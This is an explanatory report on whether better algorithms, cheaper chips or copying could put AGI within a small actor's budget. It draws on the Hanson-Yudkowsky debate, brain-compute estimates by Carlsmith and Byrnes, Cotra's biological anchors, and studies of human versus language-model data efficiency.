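# Whether algorithmic efficiency gains could bring AGI back within reach of small actors

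## What does it mean for AGI to be within reach of a small actor?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Developers make today's most capable AI systems by training neural networks. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, which start out random, until the network predicts text or completes tasks well. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips and electricity cost money, training compute is a fair guide to who can afford to build a given model.

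A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it improves with better algorithms or data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. For example, a training run of 10^24 FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP.

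A small actor is a person, volunteer group, university team or small company that can spend thousands to a few million dollars on a training run. Whether better algorithms could bring AGI within such a budget depends partly on what "reach" means. It can mean matching a fixed capability that some model already has. If that capability takes an effective compute of E, and efficiency has improved by a factor A since the reference date, a newcomer needs E/A in actual FLOP. The yearly fall in the FLOP needed is catch-up progress.

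The other meaning is reaching the frontier, the most capable models at a given time. Efficiency gains may not help with this at all. Suppose a small team trains with compute C₁, the largest developer trains with C₂, and both use the same methods, with algorithmic efficiency A. Their effective computes are A·C₁ and A·C₂, so the ratio between them is C₁/C₂ whatever the value of A. A no longer cancels if one side keeps its methods secret, or if an improvement is scale-dependent, saving a larger factor of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

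### The early expectation of a small team

Early writers on AI risk often expected a few people with modest hardware to build AGI first. The best-known statement of this view comes from *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, a debate at the trading firm Jane Street between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They mainly disagreed about a scenario that Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a programming team much like the AGI projects of the time obtains some deep new insights, combines them with published science, works for a while in its basement, and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

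Yudkowsky thought a small team could do this for several reasons. The human genome has only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body, and human brains have nearly the same areas as chimpanzee brains, so he inferred that the design behind human intelligence is compact. He guessed that about ten more major insights were missing, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He also observed that AI projects in 2011 mostly wrote their own code and shared little with each other, so a team lost little by working alone. In the blog exchange before the debate, he had roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

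Hanson thought the scenario had a small chance, enough to justify some people working on it. He argued that a mind's power comes mainly from how much it knows and can do, much as New York's power comes from the people and businesses in it. A better-designed city in the desert would attract few of them. He added that other people have computers in their basements too, and if they trade small improvements with one another, a lone project would need an enormous advantage to stay ahead of them all. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was conflating two questions, whether a far better algorithm is possible and whether a single project would hold it. The answers can differ, since a cheap route to AGI could exist and still reach everyone at about the same time, with the largest companies among the first to use it.

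Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later cited the small-team view when criticizing Yudkowsky's judgment about how research works. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he listed the two examples he thought most relevant: Yudkowsky "incorrectly predicting" that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson, and "expressing the view" that a small group rather than a large industry would probably produce real AI.

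Readers have disagreed about whether Christiano's passage says Yudkowsky made a failed prediction. Its wording does not, since "incorrectly" applies to the clause about the Higgs boson, and the clause about small groups has its own verb. One writer had summarised the passage as a claim of failed prediction, but after a reader objected, changed the summary to say that Christiano offered the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment, which seems right. The stronger phrase "improbable and crazy" comes from a separate comment, in which Christiano applied it to nine people taking over the world with AI, a bigger feat than building AGI first. In the same comment, he doubted that Yudkowsky had made enough precise predictions to score.

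On the page of the debate that Christiano cites, Yudkowsky also made a milder claim than Christiano's paraphrase suggests. He described what he and his colleagues "tend to visualize" and gave no odds, though a few minutes later he claimed very strong reason to expect a localized intelligence explosion. A prediction about who builds the first AGI can't be settled until people agree that somebody has built it, but the record so far does count against his picture of how the field would get close.

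### What the leading systems take

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest known training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have used more. Extrapolating the fivefold trend puts the largest run by the autumn of 2026 near 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but nobody has published such a figure for a particular model.

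Estimates for other developers are less precise. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative. For some models, it infers compute from benchmark scores. This method assumes typical algorithmic efficiency, so the resulting figures cannot be evidence that a developer was unusually efficient.

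Runs of this size are becoming less rare among large companies. The first model over 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch's extrapolation gives around 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Data centers are growing too. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than twenty training runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

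However, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15%, counting research, training and everyday use. These companies also rent much of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The price of renting enough chips is therefore a bigger obstacle for a small actor than a physical shortage of chips outside the leading companies.

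### Three budgets

A price per FLOP turns these quantities into money. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If the cost was $30 million, Epoch AI's central estimate of the training compute implies about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Hardware rental prices give a similar figure. A data-centre chip that has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, averages 40% of that on useful work and rents for $2 an hour would perform 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, or about 7 × 10^17 per dollar.

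The round figure of 10^18 could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, since both the cost and the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet are uncertain. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic push it upwards. It is good enough for separating budgets that lie a hundredfold apart:

| Budget for one run | Training compute | Chips and time, at $2 per chip-hour | Share of Grok 4's training compute |
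|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | about 10^22 FLOP | 8 chips for 26 days | 1/50,000 |
| $1 million | about 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 chips for 3 weeks | 1/500 |
| $100 million | about 10^26 FLOP | 50,000 chips for 6 weeks | 1/5 |

An enthusiast or a graduate student can find $10,000. A million dollars is a large grant or a start-up's early funding, and is near the upper end of what a small actor can spend. The $100 million budget is well above that range, but it still matters because hundreds of companies and most governments could afford AGI at that price, and that world would be very different from one where only a handful of actors could build it.

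At the same price, Grok 4's training compute would cost about $500 million. A month of compute at the largest data centre of December 2025 would cost around $400 million, based on Lee's figure and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. These estimates use rental prices rather than the developers' own accounts, but they show the size of the gap a small actor would have to close.

A single successful run also costs less than the experiments needed to find out how to do something new. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the big companies spend a lot of their compute on experiments that compare training recipes. In it, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run. Grok 4 shows why, since xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet observers did not find it markedly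 better than smaller rivals. Some suspected that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements the other companies had. A small team can skip most of the experiments by copying a known recipe, but if it hopes to invent one, its million dollars must also cover the failed attempts.

### Four ways the cost could fall

Present methods could keep improving. Researchers find better network designs, cleaner data and less wasteful training settings, and each gain lets developers train a more capable model with the same number of FLOP. Most of this work happens where the experimental compute is, so the largest developers usually have the gains early. Small actors benefit once the methods are public or their own researchers rediscover them.

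Someone might instead find a different learning algorithm. People learn a great deal from far less text than language models need, an advantage the field calls higher sample efficiency. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks an algorithm of that general kind could be trained from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card. If he is right, all three budgets in the table are more than enough, and the main obstacle is finding the algorithm. This route is the closest to the basement scenario, and past rates of improvement in language models are of little use in predicting when or whether someone will find such an algorithm.

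Copying a model is cheaper than developing one, but it requires an existing model to copy. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. A small actor can also obtain stolen parameters. In all these cases someone else has paid for most of the training, so a falling price for the copy is weak evidence that anyone could have made the original cheaply.

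Chips could also get cheaper, which is not an algorithmic gain. If a dollar buys ten times as many FLOP, the $1 million budget buys 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24. But Hanson's remark about other people's basements applies here too, because every buyer benefits and a company with a thousand times the money still buys a thousand times the compute.

The four can combine, and the savings multiply where they are independent. They affect government controls differently, though. Many proposals for controlling AI depend on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. Cheaper chips don't change how much compute a model takes to train, but they let more people afford enough to reach the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability below the threshold.

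### Running a model, and arriving late

A developer pays to train a model once, but running it costs money every time it is used. A common rule of thumb is that training a standard language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running it takes two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $6 million at the price above. Running it for a million tokens takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or 20 cents, though real costs are higher because chips are usually less busy when running a model than when training one.

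So a system can be far too expensive for a small actor to train but well within its means to run. The desktop estimate from Yudkowsky's blog exchange was for running a mind and didn't include the computation needed to find one. A small actor might also be able to train an AGI but run it only slowly, since a model that writes thirty times as much intermediate text before each answer needs about thirty times as much computation per answer. Memory is another constraint. At one byte per parameter, the model in the example fills 100 gigabytes, several times what a consumer graphics card holds.

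"Within reach" can also mean either that a small actor builds AGI first or that it does so years later. The early expectation was that a small team would be first. Building AGI later is much easier, because the team knows that it can be done and often knows roughly how. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first AGI takes 10^28 FLOP, which costs $10 billion at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would together have to cut the cost by a factor of 10,000 to bring it down to $1 million, and by a factor of a million to bring it down to $10,000. If the cost fell by a steady factor g each year, cutting it by a factor of F would take log F / log g years. At a threefold fall per year, the $1 million version would come a little over eight years after the first, and the $10,000 version between twelve and thirteen years after. At a tenfold fall per year, the delays would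 be four and six years.

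## What does the brain's twenty-watt budget show about the cost of intelligence?

The human brain is the best evidence that general intelligence can run on little power. It does the full range of human intellectual work on about 20 watts, less than a laptop charger supplies, and it is a physical system subject to the same laws as a computer. People who expect AGI on modest hardware usually also argue that, because brains learn on 20 watts, a machine could in principle learn with as little energy as a person does.

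A brain running on twenty watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, which would cost $350 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take a single data-centre chip, averaging 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 350 million hours. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking, the run used about 350 million kilowatt-hours. By this rough estimate, which is not xAI's own, training Grok 4 took about a hundred thousand times as much energy as a brain uses in those twenty years.

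That ratio is a poor guide to how much cheaper AGI could become. A watt is one joule per second, and the amount of computation a joule can power depends on the hardware. Energy is also a small part of the price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about 10 cents of the $2 it costs to rent such a chip for an hour, so a chip as energy-efficient as a neuron would cut the price by only about 5%. To find out what the brain implies about cost, one has to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's work.

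### Counting the brain's operations

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer the question in its title. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts and asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough to build a similar bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

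He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which he also sets out in a shorter article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across connections called synapses. The method multiplies three quantities:

FLOP per second ≈ synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Together these give 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Computing when each of the 10^11 neurons fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which adds a total in the same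 range. Carlsmith thinks the range plausibly covers learning too. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add little.

One detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply a much higher figure, about 10^21 FLOP per second for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and redundant, so a computer might not have to model each of them, and Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

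Carlsmith's other methods are cruder. One starts with the computation needed to partly reproduce the work of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole. If the retina only detects edges and motion, as the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. If the retina needs as much arithmetic as the neural networks that predict its output, the estimate rises to 10^16 to 10^20. A similar calculation from image recognition gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, using inputs he calls "very made-up". Estimates based on how fast the brain moves information range from under 10^14 to 3 × 10^17.

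The remaining method does start from the 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and an ideal computer limited to 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. Carlsmith doesn't think this is a certain upper limit on the FLOP per second needed to imitate the brain. The brain need not work through steps that erase bits as a FLOP does, so the number needed could in theory be higher.

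Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates, and that a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second lets us split the hundred-thousandfold energy gap into two factors. At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years. Grok 4's training took roughly 800 times as many operations, and each used about 125 times as much energy as the brain's equivalent. Better algorithms could reduce only the factor of 800, which could be anywhere from 8 to 80,000 under Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

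### Would one graphics card be enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argues for a figure near the bottom of that range. By AGI he means a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a stricter standard than usual. He gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, could run such a system at human speed. This is a guess about mature technology, and it assumes that people have known how to build the system for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient. The first AGI could need far more computing power.

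Byrnes begins with Carlsmith's formula. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better figure than 10^15, that the firing rate is nearer the low end, and that 1 FLOP per signal is reasonable. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second, about what the RTX 4090 can do (8.3 × 10^13). He would cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly instead of simulating neurons, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He admits that he does not justify the size of this cut, and he treats the uncut figure of 10^14 as a conservative upper limit.

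Memory could be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, a brain would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a graphics card holds. Byrnes thinks the brain stores much less. He estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would fit in about 100 gigabytes after compression and holds a hundred times as much knowledge about words and facts as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then fit in about one gigabyte. He guesses that it takes up a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes.

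In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. He kept his 75% estimate, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But the correction matters more than he suggests, because an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a person's knowledge if it takes up 10 gigabytes but not if it takes up 100.

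Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and computer hardware, objected in the comments that Byrnes had misread what the card can do. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. By Cannell's estimate, running the brain's circuits as dense arithmetic would take more like 10^17 FLOP per second. The card could instead fetch each connection from memory as needed, but a model with 10^14 synapses would need about a hundred RTX 4090s to do this fast enough. He argued that compressing the stored knowledge doesn't help, because compact storage takes more computation to read.

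Byrnes replied that if the brain used its huge number of synapses to save on arithmetic, it should do much more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, but by his estimate it does less. That comparison treats one pass through GPT-3 as roughly equivalent to one human thought, which is a loose basis for rejecting a specific objection about hardware. Still, needing a hundred graphics cards would stop a hobbyist but not a small company. Byrnes also cites the median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which is 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second five years after the first AGI. Even that much computing power would require only about 750 of the data-centre chips described earlier, which would rent for $1,500 an hour in total.

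Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He suggested that human programmers might eventually get AGI to run on a 1995 home computer before they ran out of improvements, though getting close to that limit might take a hundred or a thousand years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim. One critic pointed out that doing even a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed would exceed the 286's speed. Byrnes added that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge a mind needs to cope with the world. The memory objection also applies to the 1995 computer, which typically had 8 or 16 megabytes.

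Nobody can rule the claim out, since the brain doesn't set a lower limit on the computation intelligence needs. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano's remark that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human, and that science might also turn out to need less than a human brain. But that result might take a thousand years to reach, so it has little bearing on what small actors could do soon.

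### The price of a lifetime

A brain's running speed can be turned into a learning cost by multiplying by the time a person spends growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the rough price from the previous section, the results are:

| FLOP per second | Where the figure comes from | Thirty years of learning | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 |
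| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper limit | 10^23 FLOP | $100,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^24 FLOP | $1 million |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million |
| 10^21 | Level that Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough | 10^30 FLOP | $1 trillion |

A reply to Byrnes in a 2025 online discussion gave a similar figure. It estimated a human lifetime of computation at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $200,000, falling to about $30,000 within five years. If an algorithm as good as the brain's existed and ran well on ordinary chips, a small actor could probably afford to train it.

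Training time is a separate problem. A single RTX 4090 would take nearly forty years to perform 10^23 FLOP. Byrnes's extra factor of 100 would cut this to under five months. Without it, a developer would need many cards working in parallel. In an earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021), he noted that DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, with about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At the same rate, 10^24 would take 140 days. That estimate holds only if the unknown algorithm can be split among chips as easily as AlphaStar's was.

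The calculation also assumes that an AGI's ratio of learning to working would resemble a person's. By age twenty, an engineer's brain has done about twenty times the computation it does in a year of work. Byrnes contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who put the ratio for AI at perhaps several hundred million. Whether an AGI is cheap to train depends largely on which ratio is closer to the truth, so it can't be determined from the brain's speed alone.

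Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used several "biological anchors" in her 2020 forecast of "transformative AI", by which she meant a model with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Each anchor was a different guess at how much computation it took to produce human intelligence. The lifetime anchor starts with 10^24 FLOP, which she priced at about $10 million in 2019. She multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, because she expected a machine to learn less efficiently than a brain. After she also ruled out very low values, the median was about 10^28 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary. That would cost $10 billion at the price used in this report. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

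Cotra's factor of 1,000 has drawn good criticism. She based it partly on comparisons between human technology and nature, in which manufactured things tend to take far more energy to make than their natural counterparts. Byrnes argues that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated neurons into the arithmetic a computer would perform. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander highlighted an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, would have given nearly the same penalty twenty years earlier or later. Such comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how good learning algorithms were in 2020.

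Cotra's other reason for doubting that a lifetime's compute would be enough has held up better. If it were enough, she argued, some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already. Developers have since used far more than 10^24 FLOP, with Grok 4 using about 500 times that amount, and researchers still don't agree that anyone has built AGI. Byrnes answers that nobody can use an algorithm that nobody has found. That is fair, but it means the prices in the table apply only to an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

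For methods like today's, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a different calculation:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation the model does to process one second's worth of human experience, and P is its number of parameters. H is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. K and α come from measurements of how much more data larger models need. Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, and got median estimates of training computation from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP, depending mainly on H. So a model that runs on nearly as little computation as a brain could take millions of times more computation to train than even her adjusted lifetime figure.

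In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that the largest error in Cotra's forecast was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. He also judged that no new paradigm had yet replaced the methods she assumed. Progress since 2020 has therefore come from better versions of those methods and much more hardware, not from the kind of algorithm the lifetime anchor needs.

### Are neurons simply better hardware?

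One explanation for the brain's low power use is that neurons are extremely good hardware. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He argues that a synapse performs something like a multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and that carrying signals along the brain's wiring unavoidably uses energy too. He thinks the brain is close to the efficiency limit for conventional computation, and that chipmakers are running out of room to shrink their circuits.

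If Cannell is right, ordinary computers may never do the brain's work on 20 watts. But this would have little effect on the price, because electricity is a small part of it. Byrnes calculates that a machine using a thousand times the brain's power would use about $2 of electricity an hour, well below a minimum wage. Commenters on Cannell's essay noted that engineers can build a machine the size of a factory if they need to. Cannell estimates that thirty years of human learning takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, close to Carlsmith's estimate, and he predicted that AGI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4. That much compute costs roughly $20 million, which is too much for a small actor but not for many companies.

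His point about memory casts more doubt on the prices in the table. He estimates that the brain moves about one byte of memory for every operation, while a graphics processor can perform a hundred to a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A brain-like algorithm that needed a byte for each operation would leave the chip idle most of the time, and the $1 million lifetime would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Programmers might be able to reuse data already on the chip, as they do for present neural networks, but that depends on how the algorithm works.

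### Did evolution do most of the work?

A newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so a lifetime of learning may be only the last and smallest part of the computation needed to make a mind. Cotra's evolution anchor is an attempt to count all of that computation. She assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Epoch AI gives the median total as about 10^41 FLOP, while Alexander's review gives 10^45. Even the lower amount of computation would cost 10^23 dollars, around a billion times the world's yearly economic output. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

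The usual reply is that evolution can't have passed on much information. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. Describing 10^14 synapses individually would take more than ten thousand times that, even at one bit each. Genes must therefore specify general rules for growing and wiring a brain, along with some drives and reflexes, and leave most of the detail to learning. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and computers with the same brain design. Yudkowsky argued similarly from the number of human genes in the 2011 debate.

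The genome is a poor analogue for a trained model because it has no room for anything like a language model's parameters, which store what the model learned from its training data. The 10^41 FLOP attributed to evolution also looks far too high as an estimate of the computation engineers would need, since evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence and most of that computation went into animals' everyday activity.

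But a compact design can still be hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only sixteen bytes, yet no one can find it by trying every possibility. The genome's 750 megabytes is also not small for a computer program. If only 1% of it described the brain's learning machinery, that would still be as much information as roughly 200,000 lines of code. Some of the design may also lie in the cells that read the genome and in the way an embryo grows.

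Cotra's genome anchor shows how much the compute needed to develop AGI depends on the method of search. It assumes a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. A developer would find the parameter values by a process like evolution, in which each test takes years of simulated experience. The median estimate is about 10^33 FLOP, or $10^15. Byrnes rejects the comparison because he sees the genome as source code, which people would write once they understood the principles. On that view, developing AGI would mostly take years of research, which nobody knows how to convert into FLOP. Carlsmith leaves open how hard it would be to find the right software, but warns that it "may be very hard to create".

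The failure so far to find a brain-like algorithm is some evidence that finding one is hard, and a lack of compute probably doesn't explain it. The 2025 reply to Byrnes pointed out that runs as large as a human lifetime have only recently become cheap enough for many people to attempt, which would make the failure unsurprising. But researchers could have tested a candidate algorithm at the scale of a mouse's lifetime many years ago. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person and lives for around two years, so scaling down Carlsmith's central figure gives about 6 × 10^19 FLOP for its lifetime, or $60. No one has yet shown an algorithm that learns about the world as a mouse does.

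## Why do people learn from so much less data than language models?

People who expect a much more efficient learning algorithm often point out how little language a person needs. By age twelve a child has heard something like 100 million words, according to the LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. The figure is rough and may be too high. One study the essay cites found that children under four hear a few million adult words a year, and at that rate they would hear tens of millions by twelve. At about three quarters of a word per token, 100 million words is about 130 million tokens.

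Language models are trained on far more data. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3. Alibaba's Qwen 3 took 36 trillion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout took 40 trillion. These totals are about 110,000 to 300,000 times the human figure of 130 million. AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

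Flapping Airplanes, a start-up looking for new learning methods, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the estimate without saying how data is measured, but the range fits a comparison of the words a person encounters with the tokens a model is trained on. Counting everything that reaches a child's senses would give a very different answer.

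These ratios also compare how much data people and models take in without accounting for differences in what they learn to do. A proper measure of data efficiency would compare how much data each needs to reach the same performance, and nobody has one for people and frontier models. A frontier model can answer questions about medicine, tax law and dozens of programming languages, which no twelve-year-old can. Models had overtaken people at predicting the next token of a text by 2022, so nobody knows how much a person would have to read to match them.

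### Senses, evolution and practice

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, estimated that a four-year-old has received over fifty times as much data through the eyes as a language model's training text contains. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second per fibre and 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes. A training text of 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, contains 2 × 10^13 bytes.

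The LessWrong essay corrects several of his inputs. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes mostly see the same things, and training sets have grown to 4 × 10^13 tokens. With these changes, a twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered about four times as many bytes as the largest training set contains, or fifteen times as many allowing for how far text can be compressed.

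But most of that data doesn't seem to be what makes people intelligent. In a reply to the essay, Byrnes says that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he gave the figure from memory. Yet people who are born blind or are deafblind are about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense directly matters. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Touch and movement might still matter a lot, since deafblind people have both.

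Evolution may give people a head start. A learner that already expects solid objects, causes and other minds has fewer possibilities to rule out. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much such expectations help by disguising the objects in a simple computer game. When they hid the main visual cues all at once, the time players needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Removing most of these cues hardly affected a learning program that played a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on them.

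The experiment shows that people use prior knowledge, but not that they inherited it, and some of it, such as the fact that keys open doors, has to be learned. But curiosity may be one of our inherited drives, and artificial versions of it have helped programs learn. Agent57, a game-playing system that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games.

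Useful starting points can also take little compute to create. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations, which contained no language. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, discusses the more ambitious idea of generating a network's initial wiring from a compact set of rules, as an animal's genome does for its brain. It suggests that this could greatly reduce the data a network needs, but this has not been demonstrated.

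Patel has a good objection to treating evolution as the whole explanation. If pre-training (the long first stage of learning from text) were a model's equivalent of evolution, a pre-trained model should pick up new skills as easily as an educated adult. Instead, developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, and the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. As the LessWrong essay points out, a model can learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, but it retains what it learned only while the example is in the prompt. Lasting changes to the parameters still take a lot of data.

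People also choose what to look at, practise what they are bad at and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in pre-training reads whatever text it is given. Learning actively ought to help, and small experiments with language models have tested some versions of this.

### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) limits one track to 100 million words and another to 10 million. The organisers' own text collection includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia. Much of the scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to two pieces of text, such as a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

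*BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that GPT-BERT won both tracks of the 2024 BabyLM challenge, one with 18 entries and the other with 32. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track, which also filled in hidden words and adjusted which ones it hid as training went on. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the two best of 18 teams used models that read a sentence in both directions. Such methods probably do well when text is scarce because hiding different words on each pass gives the model many exercises from the same sentence.

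Methods modelled on childhood have done less well. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) lists entries that sorted sentences by difficulty or began with grammar, but the LessWrong essay says such planned curricula brought little improvement. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the track for learning from images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. No entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the entries in the 100-million-word track. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that people need less data because they use their senses and learn actively, since few teams tried these methods and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience.

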